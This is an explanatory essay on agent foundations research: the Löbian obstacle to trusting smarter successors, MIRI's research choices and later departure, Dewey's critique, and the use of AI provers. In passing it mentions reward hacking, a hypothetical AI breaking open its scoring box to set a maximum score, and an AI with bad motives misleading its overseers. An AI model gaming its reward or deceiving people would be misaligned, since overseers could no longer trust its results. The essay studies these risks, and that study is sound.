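An AI system that can design a more capable successor should do so only if the successor will pursue the same goals. It can't check this by working out what the successor would do in every situation, because a successor it could predict that well would not be any smarter. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses the term *Vingean reflection*, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, for reasoning about a successor without predicting its every action. People do a mild version of this. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI give the example of someone who plans a driving route to a new city but not every step, and trusts their future self with the rest.

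When engineers need very high reliability, as with autopilot software, they often use formal proof. So let T be a set of axioms and rules for proving things, and suppose the agent acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. The successor follows the same rule but is better at finding proofs. To approve the successor, the agent needs to know that whatever the successor proves really is so. For every statement φ about safety, it needs to prove in T that

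if T proves φ, then φ is true

Although the agent already relies on T, it cannot use T to prove this line for every φ. If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, the line means that T never proves 0 = 1, and so that T is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in the 1930s that no consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, a later result, extends this to every other statement by showing that T can prove the line for a given φ only if T can prove φ itself. The agent can therefore approve the successor's conclusions only where it could have reached them without help, so it gains little from a smarter successor.

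Researchers call this the *Löbian obstacle*. An agent can avoid it by giving its successor weaker axioms, because an agent can assume that a system weaker than its own is sound. But each generation then has to give up an assumption, so an agent that starts with ten assumptions runs out after ten successors, even though the successors were supposed to become more capable.

The agent could instead trust its successors without proof. Suppose it must eventually press a button, and each day it can press it or leave the job to the next day's version of itself. It trusts that version to get the job done, so it waits. The next day's version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Demski and Garrabrant call this the *procrastination paradox*. The known ways of avoiding both problems work only for limited kinds of agent, such as one that aims for a good enough result instead of the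 best one.

Although real AI systems don't run on formal proofs, this problem may still be relevant to them. Soares and Fallenstein write that many of the same obstacles reappear in early attempts to combine logic with probability. The successor also has a problem of its own, which *Embedded Agency* compares to helping a toddler whose wants may make no sense to an adult. An adult who asks the right questions can make the toddler seem to want almost anything.

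### Why products can do without a solution

Companies regularly replace their models with better ones without proving anything of this kind. They train a new model, test it and release it if it does well enough. In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 even helped align an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which did not require a theory of when one agent should trust another.

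This works as long as people can correct their mistakes. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits had no oscillator of its own. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Testing the design in a simulation would not have revealed this unless the simulation included radio waves. An engineer who wanted to sell the circuit would have noticed the fault when the circuit stopped working in another room, and could then have tried again. Soares and Fallenstein worry about systems so capable that people would have no chance to correct a mistake.

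MIRI (2015) divides open problems in AI into those that people could already solve with unlimited computing power and those that nobody could solve even then. Most AI research, including deep learning, is about solving problems in the first group efficiently.

Answering questions about pictures belongs to the first group. Suppose an indestructible box shows pictures with questions about them and scores the answers. A program with unlimited computing power could consider every possible explanation of how the box works, favour the simpler ones that fit the data so far, and choose whatever answers they predict will score highest. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the best plan might be to break it open and set the score to maximum.

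Filling the universe with diamond belongs to the second group, although it is a much simpler goal than anything people want from AI. A score from a box would not work, because the program has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and count those with the right bonds. It also has to keep counting correctly if it learns that atoms are made of smaller particles and rebuilds its model. MIRI did not know how to write such a program, even for a computer the size of Jupiter.

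A company can usually turn the second kind of problem into the first by having people or tests score what its product does. This shortcut leads to reward hacking, but customers are satisfied if the scores are good enough. The claim that no product needs agent foundations is therefore roughly right for products whose output somebody can check.

### How MIRI chose its problems

Soares and Fallenstein looked for problems that were tractable, uncrowded, specific to alignment and unsafe to hand over to AI systems. By *uncrowded* they meant that few people were working on the problem and normal AI research might not solve it. They left out methods for verifying programs, which they considered crucial to reliable software, because an active research community was already working on them.

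This is direct evidence that MIRI's chosen problems were neglected in 2014, but weak evidence about theory in general. MIRI had removed every problem with an academic community, so its list was bound to contain problems that academics were ignoring. For example, it left out program verification, which is also mathematical and important for safety, because outsiders had taken it up.

Soares and Fallenstein accept that ordinary research might eventually supply the theory they wanted. Theory has sometimes come before its applications and sometimes after, but they think it has to come first when a mistake could be catastrophic.

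Their main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because one move doesn't follow from another as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible moves. No computer could finish that search, but the idea of a search tree helped programmers understand what their shortcuts were approximating. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion, came 46 years after Shannon's paper.

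The example supports their view that theory can guide practice, but it does not show that only dedicated researchers will produce that theory. Shannon worked at Bell Labs, the research arm of a telephone company, and his job was not to prevent a disaster.

### How close academic work comes

Critch rated agent foundations as very neglected in 2020, but he named two university groups whose work he valued alongside MIRI's, led by Vincent Conitzer at Duke and Joseph Halpern at Cornell. He estimated that about half of the world's progress in the field came from outside MIRI. Some of those results are close to what agent foundations researchers want.

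**Game theory.** In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that two programs able to read each other's code can cooperate if each cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. But such a program betrays any program that differs from it by even one comma. In 2014 Bárász and colleagues, some of them connected to MIRI, designed programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other will. These programs don't need to be identical to cooperate, and an opponent still can't exploit them. The proofs rely on Löb's theorem, which also stops an agent from trusting its successor. Here outside progress complemented the work of dedicated researchers, who started from an academic's idea and removed its main weakness.

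**Uncertainty about mathematics.** Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs. A real reasoner may know exactly how a machine works and still not know which way a ball will come out of it, because the calculation is too long. Logicians have studied probabilities for mathematical statements since the 1950s. In 2013 the AI theorist Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a way of assigning these probabilities that had the properties they wanted. Sawin and Demski then proved that no computer program can even approximate their method. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues got further with a weaker standard, which requires only that nobody can reliably win bets against the reasoner using quick calculations.

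**Decision analysis.** The highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, a problem Smith and Winkler named the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. The remedy is to correct each estimate using prior knowledge. Suppose true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and each score is the true value plus or minus 10, with equal odds. An option that scores 12 almost certainly has a true value of 2, because a value of 22 is practically impossible. An option that scores −7 almost certainly has a true value of 3, so it is the better choice.

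This solves part of a problem that matters for successors. A strong optimizer exaggerates any difference between its goal and the goal people meant. But *Embedded Agency* points out that the correction is often too hard to compute and works only if the assumptions about true values are right. A much more capable system may find options far outside the range where anyone has checked those assumptions.

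Existing theories of causality have a similar gap. They can predict what happens when someone intervenes in a system from outside, but Soares and Fallenstein wanted a rule for an agent whose own decision is part of the system it reasons about. Academics in all these fields produce useful results, but few try to combine them into an account of an agent inside its world.

### Dewey's doubts

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large charitable funder, assessed the part of MIRI's research that aimed at a complete theory of reliable reasoning and decisions. He agreed that existing theories were unsatisfactory and that people should worry about building advanced AI without understanding it. But he thought a mature version of this research had only about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if there was little other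 alignment research, and about a 10% chance once he allowed for other approaches.

Dewey's first reason was that he could find no case where a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. The nearest example was AIXI, Hutter's description of a perfect learner with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told Dewey that AIXI had inspired them, but he considered that a much smaller benefit than the one MIRI was promising. Soares replied that AIXI mostly combined ideas the field already used. He thought probability theory was a better precedent, because it helps engineers understand many systems even though nobody builds a perfect probabilistic reasoner.

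Dewey also gave weight to how few AI researchers supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review some of MIRI's papers. Some reviewers found parts of the work impressive, but overall the reviews suggested that it had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical research. Dewey considered whether MIRI's unusual style and position outside academia had put people off. He thought this had happened in philosophy, where few professionals had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory even though he believed it was good. But academics had taken up some of MIRI's other topics, such as how to build AI that accepts correction, so he doubted that poor communication was the whole explanation.

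His third reason was that learned systems might make the theory unnecessary, because developers could train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Following an argument by Christiano, he thought the AI would not need to understand people perfectly. Even a system with a rough idea of what people want would know that they don't want to be killed, and would ask before doing anything drastic. People could then correct its remaining mistakes.

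Soares was less confident that people could repair mistakes later. He gave the example of an early 1970s decision about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which seemed minor but was still causing security flaws decades later. He thought designers who poorly understood what a system was doing would have to guess when making important choices, though he did not expect that advanced AI would have to be free of bugs or proved safe.

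Dewey's forecast about the form of advanced AI has held up well, since the strongest models in 2026 are trained networks that nobody designed from a theory of ideal agents. His alternative looks less secure because it depended on people being able to approve of a system's reasoning, and OpenAI has found its models' written reasoning harder to rely on as the models improve.

He also expected that if a lack of theory was dangerous, some earlier, less serious failures would probably reveal it. The attack on Hugging Face was such a failure, and OpenAI responded with more monitoring, not more theory. That could mean theory was unnecessary, or only that monitoring was quicker to set up.

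### Why MIRI stopped

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013, then in 2017 moved much of its effort to a separate programme that involved more engineering. That programme looked for a new way to build AI that would make it easier to align than today's training methods do. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed". His assessment did not cover agent foundations, which MIRI continued to support with a small team that it did not try to expand.

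The agent foundations team left MIRI in June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time, because AI capabilities were advancing so quickly. In a late 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. The institute had by then made policy and public communication its priorities, hoping for an international agreement to stop the development of AI more capable than people.

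Mainstream progress therefore helped end the field's largest dedicated team without solving the problems the team was working on. Suppose a theory needs 12 more years of work, and there is a 60% chance of having that long. If faster outside progress cuts the chance to 30%, each researcher's work is worth half as much, even though that progress has added nothing to the theory.

This reason applies less if governments slow AI down. One reader of the announcement asked why an institute campaigning for a pause wouldn't fund research to be done during the pause. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, although he thought it was good that the research existed. So lack of time was the main stated reason, but probably not the only one.

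The researchers planned to continue independently. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski reported having been out of work for more than a month without yet securing funding. Agent foundations can thus lose capacity quickly when one funder changes its mind, whereas such a loss is less likely in a field with many employers.

### Whether small contributions add up

Even if mainstream researchers won't build a whole theory, they may still solve many small parts of the alignment problem. The comments on *So you want to make marginal progress*, a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, include an argument about whether this is enough. Wentworth thinks fields have a large central problem, and that solutions to smaller problems are likely to be useful only if they fit the eventual solution to the central one.

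A critic objected that many fields are not like this. AI capabilities improve through better data, network designs, training methods, software and chips. People can work on these separately, and most improvements in one combine easily with improvements in the others. The critic thought the same was true of medicine, mechanical engineering and computer chess. Wentworth answered that somebody had already solved the central problem in such fields, leaving only small ones. The critic replied that many people in deep learning hadn't noticed when its central problem was solved, so researchers might reasonably bet on current methods before anyone knows whether they are sufficient.

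A mechanical engineer gave an example that partly supports each of them. The hardest step in designing a surgical robot, the engineer said, was usually deciding what it had to do, such as which tools to hold and how far to move, because even the best design would fail if those requirements were wrong. Robotics as a whole, however, had advanced through many smaller improvements, and the main obstacle had shifted from gearboxes to motors and processors, and then to vision and batteries.

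Suppose 100 small advances each remove 1% of the remaining risk from today's kind of AI. Together they remove about 63% of it. If a new kind of AI replaces today's and only ten of the advances still work, those ten remove less than 10%. The value of outside work on current models therefore depends heavily on how much of it will carry over to the new kind.

Wentworth and the critic agreed that AI will probably change a great deal before it becomes vastly superhuman, but they disagreed about whether people have to prepare for that change themselves. The critic thought people might safely hand the work over to AI systems that are better than humans at every intellectual task, after checking that those systems have good judgement. The critic also guessed that careful use of current methods could bring the risk of handing over to superintelligence down to perhaps 25%, and was open to arguments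 for a much lower figure.

Wentworth replied that this hand-over contains the hardest problems. People would need to tell good research from work that only looks good on a quick review. They would also need to know that the first AI's more powerful successors will stay aligned. He doubted that any current alignment technique would still work on a system far more intelligent than people.

The critic is right that small advances often add up, and that people delegate work to those who know more than they do without a theory of trust. But people can usually take the work back if it goes badly, and that may not be true if they delegate to a superintelligence. Successfully delegating to an AI only slightly better than its supervisors would be weak evidence that the later, more dangerous steps would also succeed.

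### What AI mathematicians can supply

In 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics, including the invariant subspace problem. That problem is whether every transformation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. Mathematicians had agreed decades earlier on exactly what the question meant, and a computer can check a proof of the answer. The problem was therefore outcome-gradable, like the ones Anthropic gave its research agents.

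Questions in agent foundations usually aren't stated precisely enough for a proof to settle them. The theorem behind the Löbian obstacle is decades old, but researchers still need a definition of justified trust that a limited, uncertain reasoner could use. An AI system can prove what follows from a proposed definition, but the proof can't show that the definition captures what people intended.

Fast proofs could still greatly speed up the search for definitions. Suppose a theorist takes a month to propose a definition of trust and another five months to find out whether any agent could satisfy it. She can try two definitions a year. If an AI system does the checking in a day, she can try nearly twelve. Such a system might produce results like Sawin and Demski's proof about Hutter's proposal, which would save a theorist from working for years on a definition that no computer can use.

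As with automated experiments, this favours researchers who choose the goals over those who mainly write proofs. One commenter on MIRI's announcement at first opposed the team's departure, thinking such researchers should be ready if AI begins to speed up their work. The commenter later decided that the team would do better in an organisation that believed in the research, where it could raise its own money.

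Soares and Fallenstein thought it was unsafe to delegate their problems to an AI system, because one with bad motives might mislead the people who relied on its answers. Computer-checked proofs weaken that objection, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, but someone still has to decide whether the definitions describe the real system. Soares and Fallenstein also point out that, before anyone understood probability, people would have struggled to ask a machine for good ways to revise their confidence in a belief, or to know whether its answer was right.

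Governments as well as charities now fund alignment theory. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund that began with about £15 million and seeks researchers from fields such as complexity theory, game theory and learning theory. It may attract the academics whose work is closest to agent foundations, but funding a theory of how to supervise AI systems would not necessarily help with the problem of the smarter successor.

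### Whether it is neglected

McAleese counted about 8 people working directly on agent foundations, and even several times that number would be few. Growth elsewhere may have made this worse. One commenter on Leech's estimate of academic safety work complained that dedicated researchers had moved towards making current models behave well just as companies and academics were crowding into the same area.

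Companies may still come to need the theory. They want AI agents that can bargain with other companies' agents, and AI that can help build its own successors. Both goals make agent foundations questions more relevant to products. But a company can probably get by with testing as long as its failures are tolerable, so demand for the theory may come too late to help with the failures that MIRI worried about.

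### Whether it is needed

One argument for needing some theory is that AI may have to be extremely reliable. Critch imagines an AI operation that happens a million times, any one of which could cause a catastrophe. To be just 55% sure that none of them will, people need to be about 99.99994% sure that each one is safe. As with other rare disasters, the usual tests are far too small to show this. A theory could in principle justify that much confidence with less testing, but only if it accurately describes the system people have built, and Dewey doubted that it would.

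His 10% is still high enough to justify some research if the field is very small. With logarithmic returns, the value of the next recruit is proportional to the chance that the research is useful, divided by the number of people already doing it. For illustration, suppose agent foundations has 8 people and a 10% chance of being useful, while interpretability has 120 people and a 50% chance. If success would be equally valuable in both, the next recruit to agent foundations is worth three times as much. Interpretability becomes the better choice only if the chance for agent foundations is below about 3.3%.

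This calculation probably overstates the value of agent foundations. A partly finished theory may be worth very little, in which case assuming logarithmic returns exaggerates what a small team achieves. The field's neglectedness and its chance of being useful are also connected, because some people avoid the field after considering it and deciding that it won't work. Their absence makes it look more neglected, but should also lower the estimate of its chance of being useful.

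Dewey reached a similarly mixed conclusion in 2017. Other funders and researchers were very unlikely to replace this work, so he wanted enough of it to continue that people could learn whether he was wrong, and he thought MIRI was then about the right size for that. The evidence most likely to change his mind was a successful use of such a theory on an existing AI system. A new researcher could try to find such a use now, with much better systems to study and much faster help with proofs than anyone had in 2017.
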